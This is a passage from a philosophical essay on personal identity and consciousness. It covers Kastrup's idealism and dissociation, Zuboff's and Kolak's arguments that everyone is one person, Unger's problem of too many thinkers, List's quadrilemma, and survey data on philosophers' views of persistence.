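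Your neighbour's experiences affect you across a boundary too, and what you see is his living body. His brain activity matches his experiences because it is what they look like from outside. Kastrup thinks only living things are alters, since their boundaries don't depend on our choices. You can decide whether a hood is part of a jacket, but you can't make a chair part of your body, because you can't feel with it or move it just by intending to. This test isn't entirely clear, because you can't move your liver just by intending to either. Kastrup answers that the liver's activity may correspond to experiences you have but can't report.

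If you are an alter, you persist for as long as your dissociation lasts. Since your living body is the outward appearance of that dissociation, the theory gives much the same results as animalism. You survive dreamless sleep because your body stays alive, and Kastrup could add that sleepers have experiences they can't report afterwards. Fission is still a problem, because if surgeons transplanted each of your brain's hemispheres into a different body, the universal consciousness would be equally present in both people, so it couldn't make only one of them the alter you were before.

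### Divided patients

Kastrup's main evidence that one consciousness can become several is dissociative identity disorder, which psychiatrists used to call multiple personality disorder. He wrote about two studies of it with Adam Crabtree and Edward Kelly in Scientific American's *Could Multiple Personality Disorder Explain Life, the Universe and Everything?*

In 2015, doctors in Germany reported on a woman with dissociative identity disorder. Some of her alternate personalities, or alters, said they were blind. When a blind alter was in control, recordings of her brain lacked the electrical activity normally associated with sight, even though her eyes were open. The activity returned when a sighted alter took over. In a 2014 study, researchers scanned the brains of patients with the disorder and of actors pretending to have it, and found clear differences between the two groups.

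The studies suggest that these patients aren't just acting, but don't show that a patient contains more than one subject. Other people lose their sight without any physical damage that explains it. *Clinical impact and misdiagnosis of functional ophthalmological symptoms* links this kind of blindness to trauma and dissociation. *Modification of both functional neurological symptoms and neuroimaging patterns* describes research in which one of the brain's responses changed while such patients were blind and returned to normal when they recovered. Nobody concludes that a new subject arrives when a patient's sight returns. According to *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis*, people who report seeing nothing may still react to what is in front of them, even when scans show no damage to the main visual area of the brain.

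The German patient's alters also took turns, whereas Kastrup needs alters that are conscious at the same time, as you and your neighbour are, so he relies on older case histories. In the early twentieth century, Morton Prince described a patient, "Miss Beauchamp", one of whose alters seemed to stay active while another was in control. The philosopher Stephen Braude has written about alters who compete for control of the body or play tricks on one another. These cases are better evidence for several subjects being conscious at once, but they depend on interpreting the patients' behaviour and self-reports. As with split-brain patients, unconscious processing or rapid switching might explain the same behaviour.

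Even if such patients contain several subjects, a physicalist can say that a single brain sometimes supports more than one. It also isn't clear that a patient has a further, overall mind that corresponds to the universal consciousness. The scans show a patient's alters as patterns of activity in one brain, not as separate living bodies, so they give little reason to think that dissociation on a cosmic scale would look like living things.

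Goff objected that Kastrup criticises panpsychists for not explaining how subjects combine, yet doesn't explain dissociation. Kastrup (2020), in *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments*, replied that we don't need a full explanation, because we know that dissociation happens. For this reply to work, we would need to know that one subject had become several while remaining one, but psychiatrists know only that a patient's memories, perceptions and sense of identity can become disconnected from one another.

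### Consciousness without a point of view

The philosopher Miri Albahari thinks we can avoid the decombination problem by denying that universal consciousness is a subject. If it has no point of view, we don't have to explain how its point of view could contain yours. Albahari calls her view perennial idealism. Drawing on Advaita and on mystics' reports, she describes universal consciousness as having no parts, no perspective and nobody to whom things appear.

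This removes the conflict between points of view, but we still need to know how any point of view arises from something that has none. Mystics say they lost all sense of being a separate self, but this evidence is hard to interpret. Someone who remembers such an experience was presumably there to have it, and a person can lose the *sense* of being a subject without ceasing to be one, just as someone absorbed in a film can forget that they are sitting in a cinema.

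Albahari's view also makes it harder to regard what continues after death as someone who has survived, because a consciousness without a perspective can't look forward to anything, miss anyone or be relieved that it still exists.

### What would be left of you

Kastrup is more hopeful. He argues that if a living body is what dissociation looks like, the body's death must be what the end of dissociation looks like. In *The Idealist View of Consciousness After Death* (2016), he infers that dying restores the connections lost at birth, so our sense of identity should expand, our emotional lives should become richer and we should have access to more memories.

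The theory implies that consciousness continues after death, but not that *you* do. If you are an alter, and an alter exists only while it is dissociated, then you cease to exist when the expansion begins. You could say instead that you were the universal consciousness all along. Then nothing could destroy you, including death, but you would also be your neighbour and every amoeba. You can't say that you began at birth and will *become* the universal consciousness when you die, because it existed before you were born, and one thing can't both have existed then and not have existed then.

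Even if all your memories and intentions passed into the universal consciousness, a psychological view wouldn't establish that you were identical with it. That consciousness would be strongly connected to you, in Parfit's sense, but it would be connected in the same way to everyone else who had died, and it can't be identical with them all unless they are all one person. This is the merging of Ruth and Daniel on a larger scale. Someone who thinks identity isn't what matters could still welcome the merger, though their plans would be a tiny fraction of that mind's concerns.

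Kastrup's argument also doesn't show that your memories would survive. He compares people to whirlpools in a stream. When a whirlpool stops, the water remains but the pattern is gone. If your memories and character are patterns that depend on the boundary, they may disappear with it.

As evidence for the expansion, Kastrup quotes Anita Moorjani, who wrote that during a near-death experience she felt as she had never felt before, "this huge, this powerful, or this all-encompassing". Moorjani recovered, so we can't learn from her account what happens to people who don't. She was also describing how large she felt, and she could have felt that she was everything while still being one person.

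Kastrup cites three brain-imaging studies as showing that psychedelic drugs reduce brain activity, and others in which people taking them reported expanded awareness. He suggests that a psychedelic trip may resemble the early stages of dying. But someone on psychedelics has a living, working brain, and a drop in activity in some areas could free other areas from their control. In *The Universe in Consciousness*, Kastrup says the boundary seems to become porous when metabolism slows. If so, we might expect people who have fainted or had a general anaesthetic to report expanded awareness too, but they usually report nothing. He can answer that they had experiences they couldn't remember. The theory would then fit both vivid reports and no reports, so neither would be strong evidence for it.

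Kastrup also argues from quantum physics that there is no world outside consciousness. In 2007 Simon Gröblacher and colleagues measured pairs of linked photons and ruled out a family of theories on which photons have definite properties before anyone measures them. In 2015 a Dutch team led by Bas Hensen found that distant electrons were more closely correlated than they could be if each electron's own properties fixed its results in advance and nothing travelled between them faster than light. In an experiment published in 2000, Yoon-Ho Kim and colleagues recorded one photon from each pair, and then either kept or erased information about the path it had taken. Kastrup thinks this shows that observation can change the past. But the records of the first photons stayed the same, and the researchers saw the different patterns only when they sorted those records by what later happened to the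 partner photons.

These experiments are a problem for the common-sense picture of physical objects, but instruments made the measurements, and several theories of a mind-independent physical world fit the results. Even if the experiments did show that reality is mental, they wouldn't show that there is only one mind.

### Zuboff's single subject

Arnold Zuboff argues, without appealing to idealism, that we are all one person. *One Self* (Zuboff 1990) begins with a thought experiment about two exactly similar brains, one of them yours, at opposite ends of a table. A scientist stimulates them identically, so that each supports an experience like the one you are having now. He then exchanges a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other. Surely you stay where you are, and the same seems true as he exchanges the remaining quarters one by one. But the result is the same as if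 he had swapped the two brains whole, in which case we would say that you had moved. Zuboff finds it implausible that the order of the steps could make such a difference. He concludes that there was one subject and one experience at both ends of the table all along, just as there is one *Huckleberry Finn* however many copies are in the shop.

Zuboff needs another argument for people whose experiences differ. He adapts Parfit's example of the divided exam, so that one of your hemispheres hears a wonderful concert while the other studies something dull. You would have survived with either hemisphere if the other had failed, so he thinks you must have both experiences, even though neither includes the other. On his view, each experience is yours because of its immediacy, the way any experience is directly present to whoever is having it. Since all experiences have this quality, Zuboff concludes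 that they are all yours, a view he calls universalism.

You don't notice this, he says, because your nervous system isn't connected to anyone else's. The taste of a mouthful of breakfast you ate 38 days ago was your experience, though you no longer remember it. In the same way, your neighbour's experience of breakfast could be yours even though you never taste it.

We can accept the example without accepting the conclusion. We have many other reasons to say that the forgotten breakfast was yours, such as that your organism ate it and that a chain of mental states leads from it to you. Your neighbour's breakfast has none of these links to you. That all experiences are immediate shows only that they are alike in one way. Two new pennies are both round, but they are still two pennies. Zuboff needs experiences to be more like novels, since two copies of a novel are still one novel. A disturbing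 consequence is that if two exact duplicates suffer the same agony, there is only one agony, so torturing the second seems to add nothing to the harm of torturing the first.

### The odds of being born

Zuboff thinks his best argument is about probability. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm out of roughly 200 million reached the egg, and the same is true of each of your parents. For these three conceptions alone, the odds against you were about 8 × 10²⁴ to one. On universalism, you would have existed whichever sperm had reached the egg, because any conscious being would have been you.

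To show what follows from this, Zuboff describes an enormous hotel full of drugged sleepers. In the hard game, the organisers toss a coin 75 times for each sleeper, and wake that person only if the tosses match a set pattern. In the easy game, they wake everyone. If you wake up and don't know which game they played, you should strongly suspect the easy one. Zuboff thinks that your existence is evidence for universalism in the same way. By the usual rule for weighing evidence:

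odds for universalism after the evidence = odds before × (chance that you exist on universalism ÷ chance that you exist on the ordinary view)

The fraction is about 8 septillion. Even someone who first thought universalism a trillion times less likely than the ordinary view should end up thinking it 8 trillion times more likely.

When a recent version of the argument, *a brief proof that you are every conscious thing*, appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader objected that every order of a shuffled pack of cards is improbable, but this doesn't show that somebody rigged the pack. A defender answered that the comparison needs a second pack, put aside beforehand. It would be astonishing if the shuffled pack matched it, and the defender argued that on the ordinary view your existence depended on such a match.

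Another reader gave a better objection. Universalism doesn't make the conception of an ordinary man called Joe any more likely, since the same sperm has to fertilise the egg on either view. So Joe's existence doesn't favour universalism. The defender replied that Joe's evidence is "I exist", not "Joe exists", and that universalism makes "I exist" certain as long as anyone is conscious.

The argument therefore depends on whether Joe learns anything more from "I exist" than that Joe exists. If "I" refers to whoever is thinking, as Ludwig holds, he doesn't. The hotel guests are different, because they exist before the game and can miss out by staying asleep. If another sperm had fertilized the egg, Joe would never have existed, so he couldn't have missed out. Zuboff's argument treats merely possible people as if they were sleeping guests. This is roughly what philosophers call the self-indication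 assumption, on which you should reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who might have existed. One of its strange results is that it can make you almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains a vast number of observers.

Your existence would also be an "easy game" if you were a soul that would have received some body or other, because you would have existed whichever sperm won. Zuboff could ask why your soul exists rather than another possible soul, but he would then again be counting people who never existed as losers.

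### Borders between people

Daniel Kolak defends a similar conclusion and gave the rival views names that are now common. Closed individualism is the ordinary view that each of us is a separate person who lasts through time. Empty individualism is the view that there are no lasting people in the ordinary sense. In *I Am You*, Kolak attributes this view to the Buddha, Hume and Parfit. Open individualism is the view that there is only one person, who is everyone.

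*Identity borders* (Kolak, 2004) lists eight borders that seem to divide people from one another, including differences in body, location, psychology and soul, and the fact that your experiences aren't unified with mine. Kolak argues that none of them, alone or in combination, *has* to be a boundary between persons. Some of the reasoning is familiar from fission. In *Room for a view*, Kolak (2008) denies that fission destroys identity, though most philosophers conclude that you can't be both Lefty and Righty. If Lefty and Righty are one person with two bodies, you can survive as both without contradiction.

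But once we allow this, we need a reason to stop at Lefty and Righty. A closed individualist can reply that Lefty and Righty both developed from you, while your neighbour didn't. Kolak has to show that this difference doesn't matter either. He aims only to explain how open individualism *could* be true despite the borders between us, not to show that it is true. Catterson (2008), in *Changing the subject*, objects that even if we can't state necessary and sufficient conditions for telling one person from another, it doesn't follow that there is only one person. Merricks thinks that nothing, ships included, has an informative criterion of persistence, but nobody would conclude from this that there is only one ship.

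If Zuboff and Kolak are right, selfishness rests on a mistake. Zuboff says that your self-interest should extend to every conscious being, that punishing people because they deserve it makes no sense, and that altruism is impossible because there is nobody else to be altruistic towards. He also thinks that death, understood as the end of a person, is an illusion. But a woman who expects to die tonight already knows that other people will wake up tomorrow. Universalism adds only the claim that those people are her. It doesn't increase their number or give any of them her memories, so she may reasonably wonder what she has gained.

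## How much a theory of consciousness settles about persistence

Zuboff argues, without assuming idealism, that there is only one person, while Berkeley and McTaggart were idealists who believed there are many people. Physicalists disagree just as widely. Some are animalists, some think a person persists through psychological continuity, and some think no self lasts. To find out what a theory of consciousness by itself implies about persistence, we can imagine two histories that match exactly in everything the theory treats as basic, and ask whether someone could survive in one but not the other.

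### Two matching histories

Physicalists say that everything supervenes on the physical, so nothing could be different without some physical difference. That can leave a lot open. In chess, whether a king is in check supervenes on where the pieces stand, but someone who knows this might not know how a bishop moves, and so might be unable to say whether the king is in check.

Physicalism implies that facts about persistence can't differ without some physical difference. If the woman who wakes up on Tuesday is the woman who fell asleep on Monday, then in every physically identical history the woman who wakes up is also the one who fell asleep. Different histories can still contain different women. A distant planet with a history exactly like ours would have a duplicate of her, who would survive the night just as she does. Physicalism therefore rules out the physically undetectable replacements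 that anticriterialists allow.

Physicalism doesn't settle which physical facts matter to persistence. Most animalists say that the teletransporter kills the traveller, and that it would do so in every physically identical history. Someone who accepts Parfit's Wide psychological criterion says that the traveller arrives on Mars in all of them. Both can be physicalists. So could someone who held the absurd theory that people cease to exist whenever their temperature rises above 39°C, since temperature is a physical fact.

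Physicalism also leaves open whether your persistence can depend on facts about someone else. Lefty can be the same atom for atom in Parfit's Single Case and Double Case. Under the rule against branching, Lefty is you only in the Single Case. This result is compatible with supervenience because the two histories differ in whether Righty exists. Ruling it out would require the stronger principle that whether a later person is you depends only on the two of you and what connects you. A physicalist can accept or reject that principle.

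Property dualists think two physically identical histories could contain different experiences. Suppose Tom stays conscious all day in one history but becomes a zombie at noon in the other. On the phenomenal approach, Tom no longer exists that afternoon in the second history. On the usual animalist view, he survives in both because his organism stays alive. Property dualism adds another kind of fact to the physical ones, but it doesn't settle whether persistence depends on it.

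According to constitutive panpsychism, the experiences of the smallest things and their relations determine all larger experiences. If these basic facts also determine everything else, the same people persist in any two histories that share them. The constitutive panpsychist, like the physicalist, still needs a rule connecting the basic facts to persistence. A panpsychist who thinks that larger subjects emerge from smaller ones needs laws that specify when this happens, but such laws need not specify what keeps a subject in existence.

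Idealists differ on whether lasting subjects are among the basic things. Berkeley counted spirits as basic, so on his view the basic facts settle which spirit has which ideas, and therefore who persists. Yetter-Chappell starts with experiences and the unity between them, so she still has to say what makes this morning's mind the same as last night's. Substance dualists differ from property dualists in the same way. A theory that counts lasting subjects among the basic things settles most directly who persists, but it may have no account of what makes them last.

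### Too many candidates

Even if a physicalist decides that people are organisms, it may still be unclear exactly which lump of matter is you. Some atoms, such as those in a flake of skin that is coming loose, are neither clearly part of you nor clearly separate from you. Including or excluding each of just 100 such atoms gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, slightly different lumps, all of which contain your whole working brain. If matter thinks because of how it is organised, one atom on the skin can hardly affect whether a lump thinks, so it seems that all of these lumps think.

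The same problem arises for brains, which also have blurred edges. It is worse than the problem of the person and the animal in one chair, because deciding that people are animals does not solve it. The lumps also have different futures. If each lasts only as long as its atoms stay together, some will no longer exist by this evening.

Peter Unger raised this problem for clouds and tables in 1980, and in *The Mental Problems of the Many* (2004) he used it against materialism. Suppose you freely choose to imagine a circle, a square or a triangle. If every lump chose independently, they would be very unlikely to all choose the same shape. With ten choosers and three equally likely shapes, the chance is 3 × (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 20,000, and with 10³⁰ choosers it is practically zero. Unger thought we should take seriously the idea that there is only one chooser, a non-physical mind that the overlapping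 lumps jointly sustain.

A materialist can answer that there is only one act of choosing, which takes place in neurons that all the lumps share. Their agreement is not a coincidence, because they never make separate choices. This answers the argument about choice, but an enormous number of things still have each thought. Dualists have a related problem. If one lump is enough to produce a mind, they have to explain why 10³⁰ lumps don't produce 10³⁰ minds. Unger answers that the lumps produce one mind jointly, which is close to what the materialist says about choosing.

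Other materialists try to reduce the number of thinkers. Lewis counted things that overlap almost completely as one, just as he counted a person and her animal as one. Theodore Sider suggested that being conscious may be like being a house. All of a house except one brick isn't a second house, because it is only a large part of the first. But then a lump could fail to be conscious merely because of an atom next to it. Merricks objects that whether something is conscious should depend only on the thing itself, not on its surroundings. Peter van Inwagen denies that most of the lumps exist, because he thinks particles make up a larger thing only when their activity constitutes a life.

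The theory of consciousness makes some difference here. Many physicalists can say it is vague which lump is the thinker, just as it is vague where a mountain ends. Dean Zimmerman has argued that property dualists have more trouble giving this answer. If experience is a basic property, it seems some definite thing must have it, and any choice among the lumps looks arbitrary. He thinks this gives property dualists a reason to believe in souls. A panpsychist such as Roelofs can instead accept that all the lumps are conscious and share one experience.

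If people have temporal parts, there are also too many candidates in time. The part of your life from breakfast until supper today includes every thought you have in those hours, so it seems to be a thinker too. Mark Johnston calls such shorter-lived beings "personites". Suppose you spend today having painful dental work to avoid toothache next year. The personite that ends at supper suffers all the pain but doesn't exist long enough to benefit. If personites matter morally as much as you do, much ordinary prudence is unfair to them.

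Lewis defines a person as a maximal collection of stages, so a personite doesn't count as one, but his definition doesn't rule out that a personite feels pain. Someone who thinks that people are wholly present at each moment needn't believe in personites. Physicalists, dualists and panpsychists can each accept or reject that view, since it is about how things exist in time.

### List's four claims

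The philosopher Christian List argues, in *A Quadrilemma for Theories of Consciousness*, that no theory of consciousness can accept all four of these claims:

1. First-person realism: there are irreducibly first-personal facts, such as the fact that this headache is present to me.
2. Non-solipsism: I am not the only subject for whom there are such facts.
3. Non-fragmentation: all the facts that make up a world fit together without contradiction.
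4. One world: all subjects and their experiences belong to the same world.

Suppose Anna has a headache while Ben is enjoying a song. For Anna, the headache is present and the song isn't, while for Ben it is the reverse. By the first two claims, these are real facts, not just Anna's and Ben's descriptions of something neutral. If they belong to one world, that world contains both the presence and the absence of the headache, so it is incoherent.

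Any three of the claims are consistent. Many philosophers would reject the first and say that the facts are just that Anna has a headache and Ben doesn't. Property dualists can say this too, because they can accept non-physical facts about what it is like to be Anna without accepting a further fact about whose experience is present. A solipsist rejects the second claim. Kit Fine has explored rejecting the third, which would mean that reality consists of fragments that don't form a coherent whole.

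List's *The Many-Worlds Theory of Consciousness* (2023) develops a theory that rejects the fourth claim. On this theory, each subject has their own world, centred on their experience. Anna's world and Ben's world share all third-person facts, so Anna and Ben can agree about where the piano is, but the worlds differ in whose experience is present. These worlds are not the branching worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

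On this theory, a complete description of the shared facts would leave out which person you are, which is a further fact of a kind but requires no soul. That fact doesn't obviously settle who you will be tomorrow. In fission, two centred worlds might match until the operation, after which Lefty's experiences are present in one and Righty's in the other. There would then have been two subjects all along, as on Lewis's view. Or your centred world might end with the operation and two new ones begin. The four claims don't decide between these possibilities, because they concern what is present to different subjects, not what makes a later subject the same as an earlier one.

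### What philosophers believe

If a theory of consciousness left persistence completely open, we might expect philosophers' views on the two subjects to be only loosely related. In 2020 the online index PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785, or 23 per cent, completed it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports how many accepted or leaned towards each answer. The table leaves out people who skipped a question or didn't know the topic well enough. The percentages can total more than 100 because respondents could choose several answers.

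| Question | Respondents | Answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | 1,615 | Psychological view 43.7; biological view 19.1; further-fact view 14.9; other 26.6 |
| Teletransporter, using new matter | 1,575 | Survival 35.2; death 40.1; other 24.8 |
| Mind uploading | 1,016 | Survival 27.5; death 54.2; other 18.4 |
| Mind | 1,733 | Physicalism 51.9; non-physicalism 32.1; other 15.9 |
| Consciousness | 1,020 | Functionalism 33.0; dualism 22.0; identity theory 13.3; panpsychism 7.5; eliminativism 4.5; other 22.7 |
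| External world | 1,764 | Non-sceptical realism 79.5; idealism 6.6; scepticism 5.4; other 9.8 |

Just over half of the respondents favoured physicalism, but no view of personal identity had a majority. The psychological view had 705 supporters, but only 555 people thought that the traveller survives teletransportation. At least 150 supporters of the psychological view therefore didn't choose survival, perhaps because they think psychological continuity needs its normal cause. Survival was even less popular for uploading, where it is also uncertain whether the upload would be conscious.

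The survey's answer options limit what we can learn from it. Respondents could not choose the stream of consciousness or the denial of a lasting self as an account of personal identity, except under "other". Someone who agrees with Parfit might think that there is no answer to whether a person survives the teletransporter. People who choose the same label may also disagree. Although 7.5 per cent favoured panpsychism, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that only 2 per cent of the 1,092 people who answered a question about other minds said that particles are conscious. Some panpsychists may think that only the universe as a whole is conscious, or that particles have something simpler than consciousness.

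On another survey question, only 27.4 per cent of 574 respondents thought that any collection of things makes up a further thing, the view that leads most directly to the problem of too many candidates. More of them, 35 per cent, thought that only some collections do.

Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely than others to take part, as were men. Correcting for specialism and gender changed the figures for each view of personal identity by less than one percentage point, but this correction can't account for other differences between respondents and non-respondents. The survey also covered mostly English-speaking, analytic philosophy, so it provides little evidence of how common these views are among philosophers who work in, for example, Buddhist or Advaita traditions.

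### Which answers go together

A correlation of 1 means that one answer perfectly predicts the other, and a correlation of 0 means that there is no linear relationship between them. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other predicts. The answers about teletransportation and uploading had a correlation of 0.65, so each predicts about 42 per cent of the variation in the other. The psychological view and willingness to attribute consciousness to AI systems each had a correlation of 0.36 with the answer that a person survives uploading.

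Bourget and Chalmers list the strongest correlations in the 2020 survey, down to 0.35. None of them is between a view of personal identity and physicalism or any of the theories of consciousness in the table. The list doesn't even pair functionalism with the view that people survive uploading, though many people see a natural connection between them.

PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists correlations down to 0.1 from the 2009 survey of 931 philosophers. The psychological view correlated with surviving teletransportation at 0.375. Non-physicalism correlated with the further-fact view at 0.23, enough to predict only about 5 per cent of the variation. The list includes no correlation between physicalism and the psychological view, the biological view or either answer about the teletransporter. Supervenience would lead us to expect roughly this pattern, since physicalism gives a reason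 to reject a further fact but not to prefer psychology to biology. However, PhilPapers left out some correlations that it considered redundant or trivial, so we shouldn't rely too much on a correlation's absence from the list.

Bourget and Chalmers found a cluster of views in the 2009 results that they called "anti-naturalism": belief in God, non-physicalism, non-naturalism about philosophy, a kind of free will incompatible with determinism, the possibility of zombies, and the further-fact view of personal identity. In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), Yaden and Anderson gave the same questions to 314 philosophers. The first four views still formed a cluster in their analysis, but the possibility of zombies and the further-fact view weren't closely enough related to the others to be included.

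Yaden and Anderson also tested whether psychological traits predict philosophical views. They expected that philosophers who had been through an experience that left them feeling like a different person would be more likely to think they would survive teletransportation. The correlation was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

A correlation between two beliefs can't show that one supports the other. Belief in God might lead some philosophers both to reject physicalism and to accept a further fact about identity, even if neither view gives any reason for the other. In the 2020 survey, being British had a correlation of 0.12 with favouring the biological view, but a philosopher's nationality isn't evidence for that view. The absence of a correlation wouldn't show that two views are logically independent either, because philosophers can overlook what their own views imply.

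### Asking people who aren't philosophers

In 2010 Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno found that framing sways people in general, as it sways readers of Williams's puzzle about torture. When asked in the abstract what survival requires, people tended to mention psychological characteristics. When told about someone facing pain after losing those characteristics, they tended to say that he would still feel it. After considering both the question and the case, most people still gave psychology an important role.

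Other experiments have tested the assumption that one person can't be in two places at once. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), Sara Weaver and John Turri described cases of duplication to participants, who consistently said that the same person existed in both places. Most philosophers, by contrast, take it as a sign that a theory has gone wrong if it implies this.

In *Putting your money where your self is* (2020), Jan Woike and colleagues started from Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, on which a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. They asked 1,525 people to imagine accidents that split one person into two. The two differed in how much they kept of the original's memories, personality, body, relationships and possessions. Participants divided compensation between them or settled a claim to an inheritance,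 and said who was the original person. Most gave the greatest weight to memory and personality, and many identified both with the original.

If those participants also thought that the two resulting people were different from each other, their answers broke the rule that identity is transitive. But their answers were consistent if they thought, as Kolak does, that a single person has two bodies after fission, or if they meant only that both people are very like the original. Dividing the money doesn't show which they meant, because a judge could think it fair to compensate both people without believing that either is the original.

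In 2015 Kevin Tobia reported that people were more likely to say that a man was no longer the same person if an injury had made him cruel than if it had made him kind. Whether a person survives a change is unlikely to depend on whether it is for the better, so at least some of the participants were probably using "the same person" in the everyday sense, to talk about his character.

Even if researchers could remove this ambiguity, philosophers would still disagree about whether the answers are evidence of what makes people persist. Register argues that how we think about the self partly determines what a self is. If so, experiments on ordinary judgements can tell us something about selves as well as the word "self". An animalist can accept that people think of themselves as going wherever their memories go, but reply that they are mistaken, as sailors were when they thought of whales as fish.
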